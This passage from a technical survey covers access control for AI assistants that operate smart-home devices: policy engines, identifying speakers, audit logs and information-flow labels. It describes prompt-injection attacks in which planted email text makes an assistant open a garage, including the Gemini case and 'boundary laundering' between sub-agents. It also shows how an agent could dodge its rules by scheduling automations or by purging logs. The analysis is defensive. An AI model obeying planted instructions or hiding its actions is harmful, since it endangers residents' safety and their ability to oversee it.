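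IoTGuard adds code to each app before the owner installs it. When the app is about to act, this code sends the triggering event and the planned action to a server. The server keeps a graph that connects one app's action to the next app's trigger. If a path in the graph leads to a forbidden state, such as an unlocked door with nobody home, the server rejects the action. Owners can instead choose to approve or refuse such actions themselves.

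Celik and colleagues tested 20 apps with deliberate flaws, and IoTGuard caught all 12 violations. They also ran 65 published apps in a simulated home, where IoTGuard enforced 11 different policies. The published apps may conflict less often in real homes, because the team connected some of them to every switch in the house. The checks added about 90 milliseconds to a delay of roughly half a second, and 122 milliseconds when ten apps interacted. The added time is short compared with the second or more that a real device often takes to respond.

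Several systems followed:

- PATRIOT, which *A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification in IoT* (2022) describes, also blocks an app's action when it would violate a policy.
- IoTSafe, by Ding, Hu and Cheng, takes account of physical effects. A heater might warm a room until another automation opens the window, although no message passes between the two.
- *MAVERICK* (2023) moves the check out of the apps and into a separate mediator, so it does not depend on modified apps.
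- *EnvGuard* (2023) carries out a corrective action after it detects a violation.

### Automations that an agent writes

An agent that can save automations can move a device without ever calling for it to move. Suppose it writes this one:

```yaml
alias: Air the garage
triggers:
  - trigger: time
    at: "02:00:00"
actions:
  - action: cover.open_cover
    target:
      entity_id: cover.garage_door
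```

When an assistant saves an automation that opens the garage at two in the morning, an MCP gateway receives only the call that saves the automation's text. The hub later opens the garage itself, without sending a call through the gateway. The Dogwood rule about the motion alert does not apply either, because no agent is asking to open anything.

The simplest solution is to forbid the agent to write automations. A stricter version of Sistla and colleagues' policy similarly blocks scheduled jobs and background processes, because Tether cannot track what they do later. In a home, the ban would also have to cover scripts, edits to existing automations, and changes to the hub's configuration files. The household would lose a useful service, since writing automations by hand is tedious.

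Another option is for the enforcement point to use the policy engine to check each action in an automation before saving it. In the example above, it has to check whether the action is allowed at 02:00 rather than in the afternoon, when the agent wrote the automation. This is harder when the trigger is a motion sensor that could go off at any time, or when the automation uses a template to choose its target at run time. A cautious check would reject anything it couldn't evaluate in advance. It could still miss the patio-door problem, because the text of one automation doesn't show what the others will do in response.

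A policy engine inside the hub can check the action again when the automation runs, using the facts at that moment. IoTGuard did this in simulation, but it did not need to track who wrote each automation. If the hub treats every automation as if the household wrote it, an agent can escape its rules by saving a forbidden action for later. The hub therefore needs to record each automation's author and keep applying the agent's rules to any automation the agent wrote or edited.

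A reasonable compromise is to let the agent save automations that are switched off. An adult reads each one before turning it on, and the hub still checks the automation's actions when it runs. This works only if the rules forbid the agent from turning on its own drafts.

### Stale and wrong facts

If an adult leaves the house and the battery in their phone dies, the hub may go on showing that adult as home. A rule can require a recent report:

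```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"cover.open_cover",
  resource in Group::"garage_doors"
)
when {
  context.adult_home &&
  context.minutes_since_phone_report <= 10
};
```

An age limit on readings suits devices that report regularly. If a door sensor reports only changes, its last reading may still be correct hours later, so it is better to check whether the sensor is still connected.

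Policy engines usually depend on other software to keep track of the facts they need. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes an engine that keeps no state and relies on the calling program to send a complete snapshot of those facts for every decision. If the snapshot is old, the engine can give a wrong answer without reporting an error. The mediator in *MAVERICK* keeps its own copy of the devices' states and updates it from their messages, but a lost message or a faulty sensor can still make the copy wrong.

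Some recent sensor readings are wrong, as when a motion sensor reacts to a dog. For a lock, the household could require two independent signs that an adult is home, such as the presence of their phone and a recently used door code. If the two disagree, the system would treat whether an adult is home as "unknown".

### When the policy engine is down

If the engine crashes or loses its connection, the enforcement point gets no answer and must either refuse the action (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). The *Agent Control Specification* fails closed, and Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* also covers fail-closed behavior. Failing closed suits a company's software better than a door lock, which may have to open in an emergency.

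If doors unlocked whenever the engine failed, a burglar could get in by cutting its power. But a fire may also damage the engine, and refusing to unlock the doors could then keep a neighbor or a firefighter outside. The rules in *IOTGUARD* require the door to be locked when the residents are away or asleep and unlocked when there is smoke, so they conflict during a fire at night. The owner is supposed to decide which rule takes priority. Otherwise, IoTGuard may apply the first rule that matches or ask the owner, who could be asleep.

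The household can avoid the conflict by not sending both kinds of command through the same engine. The automation that unlocks the door on smoke can run in the hub without asking the engine, as long as the agent cannot edit it. People inside should be able to open the door by hand even if every computer in the house has failed. The agent's own requests could follow a short list stored at the enforcement point:

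| Request while the engine is down | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Unlock a door or open the garage | Refuse |
| Turn off the motion alert | Refuse |
| Lock the front door | Allow, unless a smoke alarm is sounding |
| Set the heating | Allow between 17 and 23 degrees |
| Turn lights on or off | Allow |

The smoke exception means a faulty sensor could unlock the house while the family is away. Requiring two sensors to detect smoke would make this less likely, but would also delay unlocking in a real fire.

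### Finding out what happened

After a mistake, the adults need to know what changed and why. Home Assistant attaches a context to each action and state change, which can identify the user account involved and link the change to whatever triggered it. This would help them trace the patio door back to the lights. But if ChatGPT and an adult use the same account, the context would not show which of them opened the garage.

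The policy engine's log also includes requests that never reached the hub. In the session history that AWS describes, a completed action appears as a response and a denied one as an error. AWS can also record whether the engine evaluated any temporal rules, but this entry does not show whether one of them decided the request. IoTGuard's console is more helpful to a homeowner because it displays the violated rule, the chain of apps that led to the violation and the blocked action.

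| Question | Hub's log | Policy engine's log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the door unlock? | Yes, if the lock reported it | No, only whether the engine allowed it |
| Was it the adult or the AI app? | Only if they have separate accounts | Only if they are separate principals |
| Which rule decided? | No | Yes, if the software saves the engine's reasons |
| Did the agent try something forbidden? | No, if a gateway stopped it | Yes |

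An investigator needs both logs, and matching them by time becomes unreliable when several commands arrive in the same second. The enforcement point could help by numbering each call and writing the number in both logs. The adults should also keep a copy of the logs where the agent cannot reach it, because an agent with the hub's administrator tools could use the recorder.purge action to delete the stored history.

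### Undoing actions and withdrawing access

Opposite commands reverse some home actions more completely than others.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change the lights or heating | Restore the earlier setting | Little, if someone notices soon |
| Unlock the front door | Lock it | A person who has already come in |
| Open the garage | Close it | A person or missing property, and a risk of hitting something in the doorway |
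| Turn off the motion alert | Turn it on | Movement that nobody heard about |
| Add a PIN to a lock | Delete the PIN | Visits by anyone who used it |
| Delete an automation | Restore it from a backup | Whatever it failed to do in the meantime |
| Send a message | Usually impossible | The recipient has the information |

Home Assistant can save the current state of chosen devices as a temporary scene before the agent changes them, then restore that scene to undo the changes. This works well for lights, but restoring the scene also overwrites any adjustment someone has made to a lamp by hand since the save.

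Automatic correction, as in *EnvGuard*, can be faster than waiting for an adult, but automatically closing a garage door could trap someone. Celik and colleagues describe owners on holiday who want to let a security service in, but a policy keeps the door locked. The researchers leave what to do after a block to future work.

To stop an agent from doing more, an adult can delete the MCP integration in Home Assistant's settings, which closes the addresses that AI apps use. They should also revoke the app's access token, because it may still work on the hub's other interfaces. Neither step undoes the changes the agent has already made. An automation it created to open the garage at two in the morning will still run, and a PIN it added will still open the door. An adult therefore has to review the automations, scripts, labels and door codes that changed while the agent had access. The hub's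 log helps only if it shows which changes the agent made.

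## Who is speaking, and whether they mean the assistant

A guest in the kitchen says to the smart speaker, "Let the delivery person in." The household may want to treat a guest's request differently from an adult resident's, but a rule can do that only if some part of the system can tell that the guest spoke. The system also has to judge whether the guest was talking to the assistant, because people say similar things to each other.

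### Evidence about the person asking

A request can come with an account, a room, a recognized voice, or no evidence at all about who made it.

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A logged-in account | Someone is using that account | The child borrows a parent's unlocked phone |
| A device in a room | Where the microphone is | The guest walks into the parents' bedroom |
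| A recognized voice | The sound resembles a stored voice | A recording or a similar voice passes |
| Nothing | The microphone picked up some words | The words came from the television |

The record that Home Assistant passes to its tools covers only the first two rows, so a developer who added voice recognition would have to pass the result to the tools separately. If an adult types a request while logged in, a rule could use that account. For the guest's request, the record identifies the kitchen device, no matter who spoke to it.

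### Voice recognition in commercial assistants

Google's speakers can learn the voices of up to six people in a home through a feature called Voice Match. When the assistant recognizes a person's voice, it can give them "personal results", such as their reminders, according to Google's *Turn on voice recognition with Voice Match*. If it doesn't recognize the voice, it treats the person as a guest and withholds those results.

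This protects the adults' calendars but does not by itself keep a stranger from using the devices. Google tells owners that anyone they invite in may be able to interact with the home's connected devices, and that the assistant can mistake a recording or another person's voice for the owner's. Such a mistake could reveal a calendar appointment or, if the assistant controls a lock, open the house.

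*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) described voice recognition at the time as a hint for personalization rather than a security boundary. Most of what Google and Amazon document still fits that description, though both now use voice recognition to restrict a few things. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a household can limit spoken searches of its camera history to people whose voices the assistant recognizes. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* describes a setting that accepts purchases only from recognized household members. Alexa can also identify people by their faces on some devices with screens, or by a nearby phone, according to Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?*

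For children, both companies focus on filtering content, which doesn't determine whether a child may open a door. A child's voice profile gives them what Amazon's *Create an Alexa Voice ID for Your Child* calls a "kid-friendly experience". Google's newer assistant, Gemini for Home, always filters its answers to children whose voices it recognizes, and by default it also filters its answers to guests.

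Google handles device permissions mostly through accounts in its app. An Admin controls everything. A Member gets basic controls, and an Admin can separately let them change settings or see activity such as lock history. According to Google, accounts for children under 13 start as Members with both of these permissions off, but Android Authority reports that such children can still unlock doors. A guest without an account in the app can still talk to the speaker, because Gemini for Home becomes available to everyone in the home once the household switches to it.

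Households can also turn on Guest Mode, which hides personal results and deletes the assistant's recordings and activity from the owner's account. Anyone in the home can turn it off by voice, so it does little to restrain a guest. Guest Mode is good for the guest's privacy, but if someone asks the assistant to open the front door while it is on, the adults lose one record that could help them find out who asked.

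Apple's HomeKit, as He and colleagues described it in 2018, let an owner give each invited person full control or view-only access, and allow control from anywhere or only from inside the home. Apple may have changed these options since. The options depend on the invited person's account, so they are also hard to apply to someone speaking in the kitchen.

### Whose authority opens the door

Suppose one of the adults set up the assistant, which sends commands through that adult's account. When the guest asks the assistant to unlock the door, it turns the request into lock.unlock, and the hub checks the adult's rights, not the guest's. The adult is allowed to unlock the door, so the hub unlocks it, even though nobody gave the guest that authority.

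Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them for someone who has fewer. The household's records can also attribute a request to the wrong person. If a Google speaker doesn't recognize the guest's voice, Google may store the request in the owner's account, where the owner could later find it among their own.

The remedy is to carry out an action only if both the assistant and the person requesting it have permission. A guest who isn't allowed to unlock the front door shouldn't be able to do so through an assistant that is. Similarly, if an adult may delete automations but the assistant may not, the adult's request to the assistant should fail.

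Sometimes the adults do want the guest to let a courier in. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a permission, which allows a particular operation, from a grant, which passes part of a user's authority to an agent for a task under stated conditions. In their terms, an approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. A household needs something like a grant for people as well. Before going out, an adult could let the guest have the assistant open the front door once that afternoon, and the software could store this:

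```yaml
requester: guest
evidence_required: recognized_voice
agent: assistant
granted_by: adult_1
action: lock.unlock
resource: lock.front_door
valid_from: "2026-12-05 13:00"
valid_until: "2026-12-05 15:00"
uses_left: 1
may_pass_on: false
withdrawn: false
```

The record stores the requester separately from the evidence of who they are, so the household can require stronger proof for a lock than for a lamp. The may_pass_on field stops the guest from passing the permission to a friend. The record also names the adult who granted the permission, so that adult can withdraw it and anyone reading the log can see whose authority the guest used. The log should also include the account that sent the command to the hub. Software outside the model has to fill in the speaker's identity, because an attacker could plant an instruction that falsely identifies the speaker as an adult.

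A policy engine can then use the result. In Cedar, the rule could be:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action in [Action::"lock.unlock", Action::"lock.open"],
  resource in Group::"entrances"
)
unless {
  (context has requester &&
   context.requester in Group::"adults") ||
  (context has valid_grant && context.valid_grant)
};
```

If the system can't identify the speaker and finds no matching grant, the door stays locked. Satisfying this rule only removes one reason to refuse, so the assistant also needs a permit policy before it can unlock the door.

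Withdrawing permission becomes complicated when more than one person can grant it. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that keeps access to a shared agent open as long as at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid. If both adults had let the guest use the door and only one changed their mind, this rule would leave the guest with access. For a lock, a household might prefer to let either adult end the guest's access.

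### What people want to allow

Weijia He and colleagues asked 425 people in the United States, recruited online, what they would let others do in a smart home. Each participant considered one of 22 actions, such as turning lights on or deleting a lock's log. They said whether a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbor should each be able to do it always, sometimes or never.

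Averaged over the actions, the share who answered "always" varied enormously:

| Person | "Always" |
|---|---|
| Spouse | 93.5% |
| Visiting relative | 18.1% |
| Babysitter | 10.3% |
| Child of 8 | 8.3% |
| Neighbor | 0.7% |

The answers also varied by action on the same device. For a voice assistant, an average of 32.5% of respondents would never let the other person play music, while 59.7% would never let them order things online. A single permission for the whole assistant can't allow music while blocking orders.

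A single ranking of people can't determine who should have access to each function. Participants were generally a little more willing to give access to a visiting relative than to a babysitter. But 57.1% would never give the relative access to live video, compared with 33.3% for the babysitter, who might need the camera to look after a child.

The closest action to the delivery example was answering the doorbell. Two-thirds of participants would sometimes let a babysitter do it, and 77.8% would sometimes let a visiting relative, often depending on whether the owner was at home. Yet one of the default rules that He and colleagues derived from the survey bars visitors from using any function of locks, doors and cameras. That is a sensible starting point for a lock, but a household that used the rule unchanged would regularly have to make exceptions.

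The survey also asked which circumstances should affect permission. On average, 78.1% chose the person's age, 51.7% their recent use of the device, and 43.6% who else was nearby. The last is awkward to turn into a rule, since some participants would allow more when they were there to supervise, while others would allow less because the person could just ask them.

These answers are hard for voice recognition to satisfy, because requiring a closer match to keep out impostors also rejects more genuine residents. For locks, people disliked both errors. Among participants who would never let a neighbor create rules for the lock, 92.9% said it would be a major inconvenience if the system allowed it by mistake. In 58.8% of the responses that would always allow such rules, a wrongful refusal was also rated a major inconvenience. One participant was concerned about refusals because "I would not want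 my spouse to think I did not trust them."

The results are better evidence of the kinds of rules people need than of exact percentages. The survey divided 425 participants among 22 actions, or about 19 for each, and the doorbell figures come from around 18 people imagining a situation. Some participants had never used such devices, and attitudes may have changed since 2018. The large differences between a spouse and a neighbor, or between music and shopping, would probably appear again in a new survey.

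### When residents disagree

Knowing who is speaking doesn't determine which resident's rule applies. One adult may want the front door locked after midnight, while a guest expects to come in at one. *KRATOS* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2019) presents a system for settling such conflicts on Samsung's SmartThings.

Each person has a priority, with 0 the highest. In the team's setup, parents had priority 0, other adults 1, guests 2 and children 3. People can add new users only at their own level or below, and can give a guest an expiry date, after which Kratos removes the guest automatically. Each resident enters rules for devices, and Kratos compares them. If two rules have no acceptable setting in common, it calls the conflict hard. If they overlap, the conflict is soft. For two people's preferred temperatures in Fahrenheit, it works like this:

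| Preferences | Different priorities | Same priority |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 and 75–80 (hard) | The higher-priority person gets 60–70 | Kratos proposes 67–75, and someone of higher rank decides if they don't both agree |
| 60–70 and 65–75 (soft) | 60–70, unless the higher-priority person accepts 65–70 | 65–70 |

In these examples, the higher-priority person wants 60–70. Kratos averages the two ranges to get 67–75, so the compromise includes temperatures that neither person asked for. That can work for heating, but a lock has no setting between locked and unlocked. If the two parents disagree about a lock, Kratos should refer the dispute to someone above them, but nobody in this setup has a higher priority.

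The numbering also ranks a guest above a child who lives in the home, so the guest's preferences win if the two conflict over the living room. A restriction on a particular device can correct this, but someone has to think to add it.

The team tested Kratos with 43 smart-home users in 14 groups and 17 devices and sensors. The users produced 219 sets of rules, most of which contained a conflict. Kratos settled every conflict and detected all 50 staged attempts at misuse, such as a guest using a device after their access expired. The longest delay it added to a command was 368 milliseconds, with 30 conflicting rules. These results show that Kratos can apply its own procedure, but not whether residents would still accept the outcomes after living with them for a month.

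The team partly answered it in a follow-up, *Who's Controlling My Device?* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2022). Of 72 people surveyed, 64 had had to revisit their settings after someone else in the household changed them. All 72 wanted restricted access for guests, but only 75% wanted automatic negotiation. The new version, Kratos+, worked with 22 devices from three brands and handled 337 rules. In a usability study, 43 people rated it 4.6 out of 5 on average. Everyone surveyed was between 16 and 44, and the team recruited partly through a university, so the results provide little evidence about homes with young children or elderly relatives.

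Kratos identifies people by the email address they use in an app, so it would be able to identify the guest if they tapped a button on their own phone. For a spoken request, it would first need the person's identity, which a shared speaker often can't supply.

### Whether anyone was talking to the assistant

A microphone can also pick up words that nobody meant as a command. For example, a Burger King television commercial made Google's speakers read out encyclopedia pages about a hamburger, and an episode of the cartoon *South Park* filled viewers' Amazon shopping carts (He et al.).

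Wake words such as "Hey Google" reduce the problem, and Google lets households adjust how readily its speakers respond to the phrase. But its optional Continued Conversation feature keeps the microphone listening for a few seconds after each answer. If the guest asks the speaker about the weather, then turns to an adult right after the answer and says, "Could you let the delivery person in?", the assistant has to work out that the request was meant for someone else.

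Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, tested whether models can make that kind of distinction. They scripted 19 scenarios, acted them out, and kept only those on which at least five of the researchers agreed about the right response. Two were still images that tested whether a model could tell if a room was occupied. The other 17 were video clips, which the team scored:

- In seven, someone spoke, but not to the assistant.
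- In three, a television or screen showed or said something that resembled a command.
- In four, a sensor or camera might report a health emergency, but only one contained a real fall.
- In one, people in the home wanted different things.
- In two, someone gave the assistant a genuine command.

For each clip, the system received a possible action, such as turning off a light or sending an emergency alert, and chose to execute it, block it or ask the user. Executing was correct for only three clips, the fall and the two genuine commands. For the other 14, the correct choice was to block, although asking was also acceptable when the residents disagreed.

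A program that always blocks gets those 14 right without looking at anything, which gives it an accuracy of 14/17, or 82.4%. It also ignores every command and leaves a person lying on the floor. To expose this, Zhang and colleagues reported two other measures:

unsafe-execution rate = actions wrongly carried out / 14

safe-completion rate = needed actions carried out / 3

The counts behind these rates show how differently the systems failed:

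| System | Wrong actions (of 14) | Needed actions (of 3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always block | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 | 17.6% |
| Vision model, minimal prompt | 0 | 0 | 76.5% |
| Vision model with scene description | 1 | 0 | 70.6% |
| Vision model with speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Audio-visual model, three prompts | 0 or 1 | 0 | 5.9–17.6% |
| Vote among three answers | 1 | 0 | 70.6% |
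| Three specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| One model judging two others | 1 | 1 | 64.7% |

The simple detectors react to a wake word, a body posture or words on a screen. Every clip contained at least one of these cues, so the detectors acted every time, treating a yoga pose as a fall and a conversation between people as a command.

Eight of the nine model configurations completed none of the needed actions, and the ninth completed one of the genuine commands. The three specialists, which separately considered who was being addressed, safety and authorization, tied for the best accuracy by voting to block every clip. The audio-visual model mostly asked the user. With a transcript, it asked in all 17 cases, though asking was acceptable in only one. When the team repeated one version of the test five times, the model changed its decision in 16 of the 17 clips, so its choices did not reflect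 careful judgment.

Giving the vision model more information often made it perform worse. Noisy transcripts led it to carry out four wrong actions instead of none or one. More video frames didn't recover the missed actions and raised the response time from 4.9 to 8.6 seconds.

Only three actions in the test were needed, so it can't measure how often these models would obey a real command. A model that obeyed 60% of the time would still miss all three in about one test out of 16. The main models were small, open ones (Qwen3-VL-30B and a 7-billion-parameter audio-visual model), and the best current models would probably do much better. Instead of testing real detectors, the researchers wrote down what a conventional one would do in each scene, without a real device's missed signals and random false alarms.

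Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors and models complement each other, since the detectors were right in the three clips that needed action and the vision model was right in 13 of the other 14. Choosing the better of the two for each clip would give 16 correct answers out of 17, or 94.1%, but this requires an oracle that already knows which system is right, and nobody has built one. The figure is also weak evidence that the two complement each other, because an oracle choosing between "always execute" and "always block" would score 100%, although neither program examines the scene.

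Their more practical suggestion is to use a physical sensor to detect possible falls and a model to filter out false alarms. The models in this test would have made poor filters. When shown the real fall, six of the nine configurations blocked the emergency alert, and the other three asked the user what to do.

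## Keeping emails, calendars and web pages from triggering devices

A system can identify every speaker correctly and still act on instructions that someone else planted in text it reads. Suppose an adult asks when the courier is coming. The assistant opens the courier's email to find out, and the email contains a planted instruction to open the garage. Rules about who is speaking don't stop this, because an adult made the request that led the assistant to read the email.

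### The Gemini finding and Google's response

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that planted text could make Google's Gemini assistant operate home appliances. They rated each attack by combining the harm it could do with how easy it was to carry out:

| Effect | Risk before mitigation | Risk after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Critical | Medium |
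| Switching on the boiler | High | Low |
| Turning the lights on or off | High | Low |

The ratings after mitigation are estimates, because the researchers did not attack Gemini again. They assumed an assistant with five defenses of their own choosing, including isolated sub-agents and user confirmation for actions that draw on outside data, and judged how hard it would be to attack. Their measure of likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the attacker's equipment and expertise. For the appliance attacks, the new average was:

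(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

An average from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely". One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and put the windows back at high risk. The table is therefore less reliable as a measure of how much the defenses help than as evidence that windows matter more than lights.

In a statement that Nassi and colleagues reprint, Google lists the defenses it deployed: explicit approval for risky operations (including device control), better detection of suspicious links, and classifiers that filter out malicious instructions. Google says it tested them against the researchers' attacks and many variations, but gives no success rates. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) adds that Gemini receives reminders, placed around outside text, to stick to the user's task. According to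 Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini shows a warning when it detects suspicious content and may leave that content out or decline to answer.

By April 2026 Google had put confirmations, link cleaning and rules about which tools may follow one another under a central policy engine. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google can change these settings faster than it can retrain a model. Gavish writes about email and documents and doesn't say whether the rules on tool sequences cover home devices.

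Gavish also writes that prompt injection needs continuing work rather than a single fix, and Gemini's history supports this. In August 2025, two months after Google's statement, the security company SafeBreach reported another flaw that could affect home devices, this time by defeating the consent step. Google mitigated it that November, according to ETtoday's *Gemini語音助理爆安全漏洞！智慧家庭設備恐輕易被遠端操控* (2026).

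### Why separating sub-agents is not enough

Gemini uses one planning model, which hands parts of a request to sub-agents for email, the calendar or the home. One of the defenses that Nassi and colleagues recommend is to keep the sub-agents apart, so that each shares its output only with the planner. The garage can still open:

1. The planner asks the email agent when the courier is coming.
2. The email agent, which can't operate any device, returns a summary that includes the planted line.
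3. The planner reads the summary and asks the home agent to open the garage.
4. The home agent, which has never seen the email, carries out what looks like an ordinary request.

The two sub-agents never communicated with each other, but the planner read the output of one and sent instructions to the other. Separating them limits what a compromised email agent can do directly, but to stop this attack, the system also has to track what influenced the planner.

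### Labels on everything the assistant reads

Information-flow control tracks where information came from and restricts what it may affect. Tether, the policy engine for coding agents, does this for files and commands. Two systems from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, applied the idea to assistants that read emails and web pages.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, which Microsoft researchers built. In its simplest form, the method has three steps:

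1. **Label the content.** The software that fetches a piece of content marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The adult's request gets T and the body of the courier's email gets U.
2. **Carry the label forward.** Anything that the model produces from both kinds of content gets U. Nobody can reliably tell which words influenced a model's answer, so the answer takes the worst label among everything the model read.
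3. **Check before acting.** A sensitive tool call goes ahead only if the decision to make it and all its arguments have the label T. Otherwise the system refuses the call or asks a person.

If ℓ₀ is the label of the decision and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the arguments, the check is:

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

The symbol ⊔ gives the worse of two labels, so a single U blocks the call. The check doesn't depend on whether the model followed the planted line, so cleverer wording doesn't help an attacker. However, the check also treats a harmless email the same as a malicious one.

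Used alone, these steps are very restrictive. Once the assistant has read one email, every later decision in that conversation is untrusted, and it can't unlock anything. FIDES avoids much of this by giving the planner a placeholder, such as `email_1`, instead of the untrusted content. The planner can pass the placeholder to other tools. If a task depends on the email's contents, a second "quarantined" model with no tools reads the email and puts its answer in another placeholder. The planner can also open a placeholder itself, but the planner's label then drops to U.

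CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, has the planner write a complete program before any model reads outside content. For "Turn on the porch light when the courier is due", the program might be:

```python
email = find_email("courier")
arrival = quarantined_model("When is the courier due?", email)
schedule("light.turn_on", "light.porch", at=arrival)
```

Text planted in the email can change the value of `arrival`, but it can't add a fourth line to the program to open the garage. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's interpreter also records that `arrival` came from the email and can apply a policy to it when the program calls `schedule`.

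### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions. An unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attackers' goals, while one using FIDES with its policy checks carried out none. When the researchers turned off the checks and had FIDES only hide content, 21 attacks succeeded.

The result of zero also depends on correct labels. The researchers could look up which fields the benchmark's attacks use, and they marked all of them as untrusted, but a household doesn't know where the next attack will come from.

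Without attacks, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the benchmark's four settings, compared with 50% for FIDES and 42% for an agent with labels but no hidden content. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30% from FIDES and CaMeL, somewhat less than these averages suggest.

They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because, in practice, an agent without labels has to ask a person before every sensitive action, and the benchmark doesn't count those interruptions. Kolluri and colleagues counted them using OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that needed approval for every sensitive action finished 24% of tasks without human help, and FIDES finished 50%. Their own system, Prudentia, finished 59% by giving the planner the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. That model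 is old, and newer ones would probably do better. The counts also assume that people always answer approval requests correctly.

On web pages, Prudentia hides anything that visitors wrote and leaves the site's own buttons and menus visible. In tests on simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab, no attack diverted it, while between 15% and 61% of attacks diverted an ordinary agent. However, the only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting, and neither required the agent to read the hidden text.

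Even when each sub-agent runs CaMeL, untrusted text can still reach one of them as an instruction. Suppose the planner's program sends the home agent the instruction "Get the house ready for this delivery: {summary}". The planner never reads the summary, but the home agent treats the whole message, including the summary, as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and carried out such an attack on a system of three protected agents. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output.

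They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo with several agents:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Labels are probably still worth using for a lock, even though the newer models resisted nearly all of these attacks without help. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to large tests in which attackers who adapted their wording had some success against every leading model. Labels are also reducing task performance less as models improve. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest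 models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one additional point.

### A rule for the doors, and the plumber

In the example home, the enforcement point could summarize the labels in a fact called `outside_influence`, with three possible values:

- `"none"` if no outside content affected the call
- `"time"` if outside content supplied only a date and time
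- `"text"` for anything else

If the garage door belongs to the group `entrances` along with the locks, the rule is:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action in [
    Action::"lock.unlock", Action::"lock.open",
    Action::"cover.open_cover", Action::"cover.toggle",
    Action::"cover.set_cover_position"
  ],
  resource in Group::"entrances"
)
unless {
  context has outside_influence &&
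  context.outside_influence == "none"
};
```

The rule stops a planted email from opening the garage, however persuasive the email is. It doesn't affect an adult who says "Unlock the front door", unless the assistant has just read an email aloud in the same conversation. The rule doesn't help when the assistant misunderstands the adult and picks the wrong door, because no outside content is involved. It also treats a voice from the television as a request from the household unless another check catches it.

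Suppose a plumbing company sends a calendar invitation for Tuesday at two, and an adult says, "Unlock the front door when the plumber's appointment starts." The request is sensible and the adult is entitled to make it, but the rule blocks it because the time comes from the invitation. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes the general problem that untrusted sources may contain information the task needs, so blocking all their influence can make the task fail.

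If the adult had typed the appointment into the calendar, the refusal would be pointless, so the label should depend on who wrote the entry rather than on whether it came from the calendar. Costa and colleagues allow for this with labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data. If the company can still edit an invitation, it would stay on that invitation's list even after the adult accepts.

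For a real invitation from outside, the household has several ways to let the plumber in:

| Method | What the adult has to do | What a forged invitation could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the unlocking | Answer a prompt at two o'clock | Nothing, unless the adult approves it by mistake |
| Endorse the time | Check the time in advance | Nothing, unless the adult misses the wrong time |
| Accept any time in the calendar | Nothing | Open the door at an hour the attacker chooses |
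| Accept a time within limits | State the limits once | Choose the moment within those limits |

Endorsing data means declaring it trustworthy, after which the assistant can use it freely. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten jobs for the agent, where one endorsement replaces ten approvals. In the plumber example, the adult can endorse the time at breakfast and be in a meeting at two. The adult should endorse only the time, because endorsing the whole invitation would also approve any instruction hidden in it.

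Accepting any time from the calendar resembles a feature of FIDES. Its quarantined model can answer a question about untrusted text in a restricted form, such as yes or no, and a policy may then let the answer affect a sensitive action. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes or no is too short to carry a planted instruction. That works for their example, in which the agent checks whether an email asks for a meeting. But if a yes to "Has the appointment started?" can unlock a door, an intruder needs only a false yes to get in. Zhou and Zhang make the more general objection that restricting the form of an answer doesn't give its source the authority to decide.

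Setting limits seems the best compromise. The adult says, "Let the plumber in on Tuesday, some time between one and three", and the software stores a grant for one use of the front door, like the guest's. The end of the rule becomes:

```cedar
unless {
  context has outside_influence &&
  (context.outside_influence == "none" ||
   (context.outside_influence == "time" &&
    context has valid_grant && context.valid_grant))
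};
```

The invitation can now set the time the door opens, but not the day, which door opens or how many times. Someone who knew about the appointment could still forge an invitation that opens the door at 1:05, so the adults might also require that someone be home. If the plumber runs late and moves the appointment to 3:30, the door stays locked.

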